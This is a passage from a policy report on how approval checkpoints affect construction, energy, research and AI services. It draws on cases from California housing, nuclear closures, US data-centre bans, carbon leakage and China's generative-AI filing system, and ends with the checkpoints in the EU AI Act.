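The 28 per cent figure may partly reflect which developers chose each route, as Manville and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a developer who wants an exemption from the written standards may have to accept a discretionary review and may also have a more complicated project. The sample also contains only projects that got their permits, so it can measure delay but not how many developers gave up or never applied.

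### What the written standards cost

By-right approval removes the vote but keeps the standards, which also prevent building. Jackson (2016), in *Do land use regulations stifle residential development?*, followed California cities from 1970 to 1995 and found that each additional land-use rule reduced the number of residential permits by 4 per cent on average. The reduction for apartment buildings was about 6 per cent, according to Market Urbanism's *Quantifying the effects of California zoning rules*. If the effects compound, ten more rules at 4 per cent each would cut permits by about a third, a large loss but much smaller than the collapse in Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation.

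When Jackson compared each city with itself over time, the estimated effects of regulation were 50 to 75 per cent smaller than when all the cities were pooled. Cities with many rules apparently differ from the others in further ways that reduce building, so a simple comparison between cities overstates the effect of the rules. Researchers could easily make the same mistake when comparing countries with different AI laws.

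California's later change to its rules on backyard homes, or accessory dwelling units (ADUs), was close to an experiment. State law had let cities permit these homes since 1982, but cities could set the conditions and largely obstructed them for decades, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accessory Dwelling Units (ADUs) in California*. In 2016 cities permitted little more than 1,000 across the state. From 2017 the state required cities to approve them without sending each one to a planning commission or an elected body, according to a UC San Diego review of the policy. By 2024 annual permits had reached 30,231, or 26 per cent of new housing, according to California Insider's *Inside the Backyard Housing Boom in California*.

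The increase took years. In Orange County, south of Los Angeles, Cal State Fullerton's *Orange County, California 2005-2024 Accessory Dwelling Unit Activity* records 211 backyard homes in the 12 years to 2016, 65 in 2017, 507 in 2020 and 1,490 in 2024. California YIMBY's *How YIMBYs Helped Kick Off a California Building Boom* reports a statewide increase of 15,334 per cent between 2016 and 2022, which is hard to believe. Starting from 1,000 homes, that would mean about 154,000 permits in 2022 alone, but the group counts only 83,865 for the whole period.

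By-right approval was probably a major cause of the boom but not the only one, because the state passed further laws on backyard homes during these years. It was also not enough everywhere. *Evaluating California's Accessory Dwelling Unit Reforms* found fewer permits in neighbourhoods with very low or very high rents, and in cities with more homeowner associations, which can impose their own restrictions. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that people were already living in many backyard homes before the reforms. Some of the new permits may therefore have gone to homes that owners would otherwise have built without a permit, in which case easier approval brought that construction under review.

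### When the substitute is worse

A homeowner who can't get a permit may decide not to build, but an electricity company that can't build or run a nuclear plant still has to supply its customers, usually by burning coal or gas. Strict review of nuclear power can therefore cause harm elsewhere, even if it makes every reactor safer.

Companies in the United States used to need one permit to build a nuclear reactor and a separate licence to run it, so they could spend billions before learning whether they could sell any power. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished in the 1980s, but local and state officials refused to help plan an evacuation. It never operated commercially, although the federal regulator had granted it a full licence before it closed.

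Licensing is only one of the reasons nuclear plants became so expensive. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that over half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as engineering services and supervision, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of this, as workers on site had also become less productive. The causes overlap, because a rule change halfway through construction leads to redesign and idle crews, which are recorded as engineering and labour costs.

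The best-known study of what replaces nuclear power examines a political decision rather than a licensing delay. Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data to estimate how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The 2019 version of the study estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The published version estimates a total social cost of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths, and concludes that the avoided accident risk was worth much less.

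*Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (Severnini, 2017) examines a case in which a safety regulator played a more direct part. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, closer federal inspections contributed to the shutdown of two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley. The paper found that generation moved mostly to coal plants in the same system. Particle pollution rose near those plants, and babies born in the worst affected places seem to have been less healthy. In both cases, a dirtier source replaced the nuclear output. Both studies cover reactors that closed, so they are weaker evidence about reactors that were never built, where gas, coal or lower demand might have taken their place.

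### Blocked data centres

The data centres that AI runs on now face more local opposition than almost any other kind of construction in the United States. By June 2026 local governments had adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centres since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By October the total was nearly 500 (ABC 10 News, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). New York adopted a statewide moratorium in July (Zafar, 2026, *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*). By the day after the November elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, 46 of them in favour of tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

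A moratorium is more restrictive than a discretionary permit because, while it lasts, the council can't approve even a project that every member likes. But Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that most proposals are for temporary pauses, and only a few places have introduced longer bans.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Both figures include projects that were only delayed. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the research company Relae, which counts only cancellations, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion,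 up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a much less alarming conclusion by estimating which data centres would open late. It measures their capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that in September the firm estimated that local restrictions covered about 20 GW of planned capacity but would delay only 1.5 GW. By October the estimated delay had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21, in just three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the other restricted capacity either had legal protection already or didn't need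 the suspended approval until after the pause was due to end. The firm expected 38 GW to open in 2027.

Both sets of figures can be roughly right, because many proposed data centres would never have opened even without opposition. In Texas, for example, developers had asked the grid operator to connect over 410 GW, and SemiAnalysis thought about 311 GW of that would never be built, according to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese account of its research. Cancelling such a project adds billions to a tally of blocked investment but doesn't reduce the computing power AI companies will have. However, SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, and its estimate covers projects it already knows about. Governments increasingly impose restrictions before anyone has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), so some of the projects they deter will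 appear in neither set of figures.

Huxiu reports that approval problems delayed a New Mexico data centre, planned by Oracle and the developer STACK, from 2026 to 2029. It also mentions a New Jersey site that took ten months instead of four, but that delay happened because the company had underestimated the construction work, not because of a review.

Relocated projects are harder to count. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to restrictions by targeting neighbouring states with weaker protections, and Huxiu reports that leading companies already favour places with friendly policies. But counts of cancellations don't record whether a developer later built elsewhere, so we know only that developers abandoned the 16 projects Relae counted at the sites where they first planned them.

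State governments can cause much more delay than towns, because a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next county. Texas began an audit of requests for grid connections on 3 August 2026. On 21 September it froze permits from its environmental agency, which data centres need to generate their own power. In October, Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027. Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast, because they expect the state to provide close to 30 per cent of new American capacity in 2028. Some projects could absorb a freeze that ended in December, but one that stayed in place until new legislation passed could last close to a year.

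Barkin and colleagues worry less about politicians who want to attach conditions to data centres than about those who want to pause permits. A developer can meet a condition by paying for a grid upgrade or redesigning its cooling, but it can do nothing to get a permit during a pause. By-right and discretionary approval differ in much the same way, because a developer can plan for the cost of a known requirement.

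The federal government, by contrast, has been trying to speed up permitting. An executive order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed agencies to find exclusions from environmental review for large data centres, to use the FAST-41 programme and to offer federal land. The new exclusions and the permitting law of 2026 went further. These steps help with federal permits but don't change local zoning, and local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count.

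### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

For data centres, electricity is often a bigger obstacle than the building. An energy executive quoted by S&P Global says a large customer in parts of the United States may wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Developers therefore increasingly build power plants beside their data centres. About 55 GW of this capacity was in the early stages of construction in North America in 2026.

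The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was one of the first to do this on a large scale. It began running gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had an air permit, arguing that they were temporary. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data centre opened.

xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that the company installed and started 27 of them there between August and December 2025 without a permit, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026). The NAACP's lawyers say in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the site is half a mile from homes and that the turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of smog-forming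 nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* later gave the alleged figure as more than 5,000 tons. The plaintiffs say the company kept adding turbines, which may explain some of the difference.

xAI argued that its turbines were mobile, and mobile sources of pollution don't need the same permit as stationary ones. The NAACP replied that each turbine weighed 200,000 pounds and was over 100 feet long, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported when the organisation asked for an emergency order in May.

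In June the US Department of Justice asked the court to throw out the case, arguing that cutting off the turbines would harm national security because they power Grok, a model the Pentagon says it depends on (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*). Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling left open whether the company had broken the law.

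Mississippi's own regulator has been more accommodating. In November the state permit board held a two-day hearing and upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

Permit rules do not appear to have delayed either data centre much, because xAI didn't wait for the permits. xAI kept both data centres in Memphis but put the second one's power plant, and with it much of the pollution, in Mississippi. That looks like displacement, although xAI may have had other reasons for choosing that site. The power was probably dirtier than grid power, since the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies Memphis, generates much of its electricity from nuclear plants and dams.

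The exemption that xAI relied on was a fixed rule, and the company did not have to wait. Fixed rules save time because nobody has to judge each case, but they also let developers look for a category that allows them to skip the checkpoint. By the time a federal judge decided that a 100-ton turbine was not mobile, the first of these turbines had been running for more than a year.

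## When rules tighten in one place, how much activity moves?

When xAI put its turbines across the state line in Mississippi, much of the pollution moved there too. Whether a rule still does any good after such a move depends on how much activity moves and how dangerous it is in the new location.

### How displacement changes the total risk

Suppose a rule cuts risky activity by A units where it applies. A share d of those units (the displacement rate) moves elsewhere, and each becomes k times as risky as before. Total risk then falls by A(1 − dk). If 30 per cent of the activity moves and becomes twice as risky, the rule achieves 40 per cent of the risk reduction it would have achieved without displacement. If dk is greater than 1, the rule increases total risk.

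| Share that moves (d) | Half as risky (k = 0.5) | Equally risky (k = 1) | Twice as risky (k = 2) | Four times as risky (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 40% | −20% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | −20% | −140% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | −100% | −300% |

Each cell gives the share of the rule's effect that remains, and a negative number means total risk rises. k matters as much as d, though debates about displacement tend to focus on d. A rule does more good if it pushes 60 per cent of the activity to equally careful places than if it pushes 30 per cent to places four times as dangerous.

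The formula leaves out activity that stays and becomes safer. If S units stay and the review makes each safer by a share s, total risk falls by A(1 − dk) + sS. Imagine 100 projects that each carry one unit of risk. A review drives away ten, and six of those restart abroad at twice the risk, so the departures alone raise total risk by two units. But if the review also makes the other 90 projects 20 per cent safer, it removes 18 units, and the total falls from 100 to 84. Making those 90 projects 3 per cent safer would be enough to lower total risk.

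All of this assumes that harm matters equally wherever it happens. A government that wants cleaner air in its own cities may be content to see a smelter move elsewhere. That makes less sense for carbon emissions, or for an AI model that could help someone attack computers in any country.

### Factories and carbon markets

American air pollution law varies in strictness from county to county, which makes it a good test of whether companies move abroad when rules tighten. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency checks each county every year against national limits for four pollutants. Polluting factories in a county that fails face much stricter rules than similar factories elsewhere. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used these differences to compare American multinationals in the same industry, with data from 1966 to 1999. The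 rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent.

These increases were small relative to the companies' American operations. According to an earlier version of the study, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006), the extra foreign assets equalled about 0.6 per cent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. The displacement rate depends on how much the rules reduced those domestic assets. If they fell by 2 per cent, the extra foreign assets would equal 30 per cent of the reduction, but only 10 per cent if they fell by 6 per cent.

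Hanna regards the estimates as a lower bound on the effect of a nationwide rule. Companies could avoid the strict rules by moving to a cleaner American county, and some that did might have gone abroad if every county had been equally strict.

Since 2013, California's carbon market has required power stations and large industrial plants to hold a permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) covers 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies across the United States from 2010 to 2015. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to plants in other states, and raised emissions at their plants elsewhere by 29 per cent relative to companies with no plants in California. Companies with easy access to money made neither change.

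In Bartram and colleagues' explanation, a company with plenty of money can keep every profitable plant running, even if permits make some less profitable, but a company short of money has to choose among its plants, and the permits made California the worse choice. The companies short of money mostly moved production to similar plants with spare capacity, often in nearby or less regulated states, so they did not have to build anything.

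Total emissions from cash-poor companies rose by as much as 21 per cent, which implies a displacement rate above 100 per cent for that group. Moving the same production elsewhere can't easily explain an increase larger than the original cut, so some of the increase may reflect growth that would have happened anyway. The finding that these companies shifted production is more convincing than the estimate of how much they shifted.

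Carbon markets in general seem to displace less. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies from around the world. Economists had used models to predict the displacement rate in 25 of them, and their estimates averaged 27 per cent, with a range from −8 to 90. (A negative rate means that emissions fell outside the market too, for instance because cleaner technology spread.)

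Chen and colleagues pooled studies of what companies did after carbon markets opened and found no significant effect on international trade, or on emissions that companies shifted between their own sites. This average could still hide a minority of companies that behaved like the cash-poor ones in California. Investment did move, with companies putting significantly more of it in places without a carbon market, especially in industries that need less capital and can relocate easily.

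This makes sense if companies keep using the factories they have but build the next ones elsewhere. In that case, measurements taken soon after a rule takes effect will understate displacement. The trade results may also be low because European governments gave generous free permits to the industries most likely to leave. But a light burden doesn't guarantee that companies will stay. Investment left the regions covered by China's pilot carbon markets even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne.

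More recent estimates do show some displacement through trade. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median displacement rate was about 3 per cent, but some much higher rates raised the average to 14 per cent. Rates were higher in small open economies and in high-emission industries such as basic metals.

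Displaced activity is sometimes cleaner than what it replaces. After north-eastern American states put a price on carbon from power stations, power companies there imported more electricity, mainly from gas plants in neighbouring states. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so k was below 1 wherever the imports replaced coal power. The replacement was dirtier after the German and Tennessee Valley reactor closures, because coal replaced much of the nuclear power.

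### Stem cell research after 2001

Scientists can respond to a rule without relocating. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to work on cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but research on them was controversial because they are taken from embryos. The policy did not ban the research, and scientists could still use money from states, companies and charities.

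In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect by counting how often new papers cited the field's most important early papers. For comparison, they used early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy didn't affect. They also separated US research from research abroad. US output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected without the policy.

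Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered over the next four years. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, probably because their institutions found other money. Scientists who worked with partners abroad also suffered less than those who worked only with other Americans. The policy therefore changed both the amount of research in the United States and who did it.

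*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on total American research by 2010. It counted publications instead of citations, and found that American scientists produced 34 per cent of the world's papers on these cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies differ less than their headline results suggest, since both found an early lag followed by a recovery, and the 2015 study covers three more years of the recovery.

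States supplied some of the missing money, including $250 million for the research in 2007 alone. Publications grew quickly in the states that funded it and fell in those that didn't. American scientists in this field also worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

Tighter restrictions elsewhere had longer-lasting effects. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, as restrictive because of their laws or cultural norms. These countries produced 11 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but at least 25 per cent of the papers in the comparison fields. Scientists can often replace one source of funding, but a law that forbids the research is much harder to work around.

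Even a temporary loss could matter for AI. Stem cell research took several years to recover, and a frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

### Bitcoin and token sales

Some digital businesses can move in weeks. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to process transactions and earn new coins. When China cracked down on mining in mid-2021, the country's share of the world's mining power fell from about 44 per cent in May to zero in July, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. America's share rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August. Global mining power had roughly halved by early July but recovered by the end of the year.

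The displacement rate was clearly high, although some of the recovery came from new machines attracted by a high bitcoin price. In September, China's estimated share suddenly returned to over 20 per cent. Many miners may have stayed and hidden their location at first, so the ban apparently moved only part of the industry abroad.

Token sales look even easier to move. In an initial coin offering (ICO), a new business raises money by selling digital tokens online, often to buyers around the world. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that one venture's tokens were securities, which meant many other ICOs would probably have to follow securities law too. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, compared the number of ICOs in eight regions before and after the announcement. Europe gained about 14 more ICOs a month than the other regions did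 on average.

That number probably exaggerates how much business moved. ICOs were booming everywhere, and Europe already had far more of them than the average region, so the same percentage growth would have given it a larger increase in number. Europe had 109 sales before the announcement and 1,008 afterwards, while the rest of the world had 145 and 1,014, so Europe's share rose from 43 per cent to 50. If European sales had grown only as fast as those elsewhere, Europe would have had about 14 a month after the announcement instead of nearly 19. Its faster growth therefore accounts for fewer than five sales a month.

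Sharma and colleagues found that the increase remained significant when they measured proportional growth, so Europe does seem to have gained something. But North America didn't decline relative to other regions, and without a decline where the rule applied, nobody can calculate a displacement rate. Sharma and colleagues also warn against strong causal claims, partly because a business may register in one country while its staff work in another.

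### Lenders with fewer checks

Activity can also move to less regulated companies in the same country. In the United States, banks face stricter rules than "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, as Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) show in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*. Some shadow banks were online lenders with better technology, so the rules on banks can't explain all the growth.

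To separate the two causes, they used four increases in the burden on banks, including higher capital requirements and more lawsuits over mortgages, that affected some parts of the country more than others. Banks lent less where the burden grew most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In a model based on these results, regulation accounted for about 60 per cent of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30 per cent. The 60 per cent is not a displacement rate, which would compare the shadow banks' growth with the fall in bank lending.

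In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2020), Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks replaced banks in making loans that lenders can easily sell to investors. Shadow banks were much less able to make loans that a lender has to keep and finance itself, because they had no deposits to draw on. A lightly regulated rival can only take over work that it has the resources to do. If large AI companies faced stricter rules, smaller developers might similarly take over adapting existing models, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model.

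### What makes activity easy to move?

Companies keep operating where they have already paid for buildings and equipment, at least until the equipment wears out. They then decide where to invest next, which is why carbon markets moved investment more than trade. The Californian companies could shift production sooner because they already had spare capacity in other states.

AI development is unusual because the work can move to another country even though the data centre can't. A developer can run training remotely in another country if it can get enough chips there. That is difficult when chips are scarce, but when they are plentiful, a rule that applies only to training within one country could be fairly easy to avoid.

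Skilled people move less readily than computing workloads. Most of the stem cell scientists kept their jobs and found new funding or foreign partners, so their knowledge could contribute to work abroad while they stayed at home. Customers can also switch if a good substitute exists, as some American companies have done by adopting downloadable Chinese models.

How much activity moves also depends heavily on whether a rule applies where a company makes a product or where it sells it. A tax on domestic steel production gives a steelmaker a reason to produce abroad and ship the steel back, but a standard for all steel sold in the country doesn't, because foreign steel must meet it too. Some governments therefore charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, such charges and similar measures lowered the predicted displacement rate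 by about nine percentage points.

Drug approval mainly restricts sales. Australia lets companies start most early trials once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator, and it subsidises research. China has shortened its review of trial applications. A company can therefore move its first human trials to either country, but it still needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug to Americans.

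A checkpoint on AI sales would be harder to avoid than one on training, since a developer that moved abroad would still need approval to sell in the country it left. But it would give less protection than a checkpoint on drug sales does. A drug mainly endangers people in the countries where it is sold, while a criminal in one country can use an AI model to attack a hospital in another.

### The Brussels effect

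A rule on sales can also change what companies do in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", after the city where much of European Union law is made. Companies must follow EU rules to sell there, and they sometimes find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product.

Bradford lists five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, and its government must be able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or expensive to treat the strict market separately.

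Apple's responses to two European Union rules show how much the last condition matters. When the Union required new phones to use a common charging port, Apple adopted that port for new iPhones worldwide, because building separate phones would have been inconvenient. When the Union required Apple to let iPhone owners install apps from rival app stores, Apple at first allowed this only in Europe, since it could do so through software without changing the phone.

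An AI model resembles the phone in some ways and the app store in others. A developer that trains one expensive model for the whole world might apply a training rule everywhere. API safeguards and release dates are easier to vary by country. A large market may therefore have more influence over how developers build models than over what customers elsewhere can do with them.

### Why drug standards became stricter

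European drug regulation moved towards the stricter American standard, rather than setting off the feared race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules one after another to attract business. European regulators used to accept less thorough trials than the FDA did, and summaries where the FDA wanted full data. Carpenter and Ezell report that many observers now consider European drug regulation the stricter of the two.

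One plausible reason is that companies already had to run demanding trials to sell in America, so they could meet a stricter European standard at little extra cost. European governments had also seen thalidomide harm their own citizens after weak review. Hanna's results add a little doubt about the race to the bottom, because the multinationals that faced strict American rules did not turn disproportionately to developing countries, where environmental laws were typically weaker.

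Shared rules can limit displacement when countries don't converge by themselves. In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered the predicted displacement rate by almost five percentage points. The effect also depends on which countries join. In one of those models, predicted displacement through lost competitiveness was 28 per cent when the European Union acted without China and 3 per cent when China joined. Carpenter and Ezell caution that regulators learn less under fully uniform rules, because no country tries anything different.

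Drug standards may be too optimistic a precedent for AI. A country that approves a dangerous drug harms mainly its own patients, so its government has good reason to tighten the rules. A country that attracts AI developers by checking less gets the jobs and investment, while people everywhere share the risk of a catastrophe. As with carbon emissions, its government has less reason to tighten the rules because people abroad would share the benefit.

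## What have AI rules in China and Europe done to launches and investment?

China and the European Union both regulate AI mainly based on where people use it, so a developer can't escape their rules by moving its engineers or computers abroad. The developer has to comply, launch late or give up the market. China has reviewed generative AI services before their public launch since 2023, so its reviews have a much longer record than any American checkpoint on AI models. Europe's AI Act is better known, but its main checkpoints haven't started yet.

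### How China reviews a chatbot

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) explains that they cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not internal research and use. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials apply this phrase to nearly all public chatbots and image generators.

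The CAC can use the filing process to keep a service offline. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process by mid-2024. A company usually registers its algorithm first, which is mostly a formality. For a public product, it must then submit a report on its own safety tests, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the results, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

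Provincial officials pass the application to the national office, according to Guangzhou's official filing guide. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can skip this process and register with its local office.

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's system is a registration system or a licence. Angela Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, which makes the system a form of approval regulation.

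The reviewers mostly look for political content. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the central concern, and the rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". A 2025 national standard is now the working benchmark for filing, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard, which is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

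### From eight services to 1,245

The number of approved services has grown quickly. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* counts eight models in the first batch, in August 2023. The later figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), as reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's own *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

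| Date | Services that had completed national filing |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 |
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The CAC accepted an average of 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local offices had also registered 955 apps built on filed models. The review hasn't stopped AI services from launching in China.

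However, these figures are a poor measure of innovation because local governments pay companies to file. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 Chinese registry records and found dozens of cities offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Many of the models are also narrow tools, such as CivilGPT, which a civil engineering college filed.

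Qian found that the process typically takes two to five months. At the 2025 rate of 37 approvals a month, about 75 to 185 services would be under review at any time. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut their average from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were reporting on their own performance, and some of the reduction may come from companies doing more work before the official review period begins, as can happen with American environmental studies. But approvals rose while reported waits fell, so growth in applications doesn't seem to have overwhelmed reviewers.

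Nobody outside the government knows how many applications get stuck. The CAC publishes only successful filings, and a company can't formally fail because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. The other 55 per cent can't be treated as a refusal rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to launch them. The figures also don't distinguish developers that gave up after several rounds of testing from those that never applied.

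The CAC acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 AI bulletin. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. Some of these products may have skipped the filing, while others may have passed it and later broken a different rule.

### Why the wait costs Chinese developers little

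Chinese developers have released new models rapidly even though review takes several months, partly because they rarely have to repeat it. The registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. In the earlier example of a developer that finishes a model every six months, such a review would delay the first release but hardly affect later ones. It also means officials may never formally review a much more capable successor, which would be a serious weakness in a checkpoint meant to catch dangerous capabilities.

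The system also doesn't cover internal use, non-public research or overseas operations. A developer can therefore keep training its next model while it waits, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies might launch abroad first or focus on selling to businesses. Either would be displacement, but nobody seems to have counted how often it happens.

Delay also matters less when competitors must wait. Chinese developers all face the same review, and foreign companies face a harder one. A CAC official told the Financial Times in 2024 that foreign companies could expect a "difficult and long process" unless they used Chinese models that were already approved, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

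Apple's experience fits this warning. In July 2026, the CAC cleared Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones, along with services from Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi and three other phone makers (Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026)). The approval process had kept Apple's tools out of China for nearly two years, and the Chinese version relied on technology from Alibaba and Baidu (ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*). Mercedes-Benz, the first foreign company to get a model approved in Beijing, also used a Chinese model, from the owner of the video app Douyin (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025)). How long a foreign company waits seems to depend heavily on whose model it uses. A review like this can protect domestic developers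 from competition even if it was designed to control speech.

MERICS, a German research institute on China, blames heavy regulation for the country's late start in chatbots. The first eight Chinese models reached the public about nine months after ChatGPT. But the companies also needed time to build their models, and the government didn't publish its final rules until July 2023, so the review can't account for the whole delay. Some of it may have come from uncertainty about what the rules would be.

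China's best models are still some months behind the leading American ones in late 2026. The filing system is unlikely to be the reason, because it doesn't restrict training, whereas a shortage of advanced chips does. It doesn't seem to have scared off investors either. Merits & Tree reports that Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly US$4 billion) from a share sale in July 2026. Smaller companies may have found the review a bigger obstacle, and we can't infer from Zhipu's success how many of them gave up.

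China's record is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year without stopping launches. It is much weaker evidence about reviews for catastrophic risk, because officials can check a chatbot's political answers by asking it questions, while testing whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack takes rarer expertise and probably more time.

### Which parts of Europe's AI Act are checkpoints?

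The AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses and requires documentation for others. It also creates checkpoints for "high-risk" systems, but in most cases the company runs the checkpoint itself.

| Part of the Act | What must happen before launch | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The developer prepares documentation and, for the most capable models, assesses and reduces serious risks | August 2025 |
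| Labels on AI-generated content | The provider builds in a way to mark and detect it | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control | The provider checks that the system complies, usually without an outside reviewer | 2 December 2027 |
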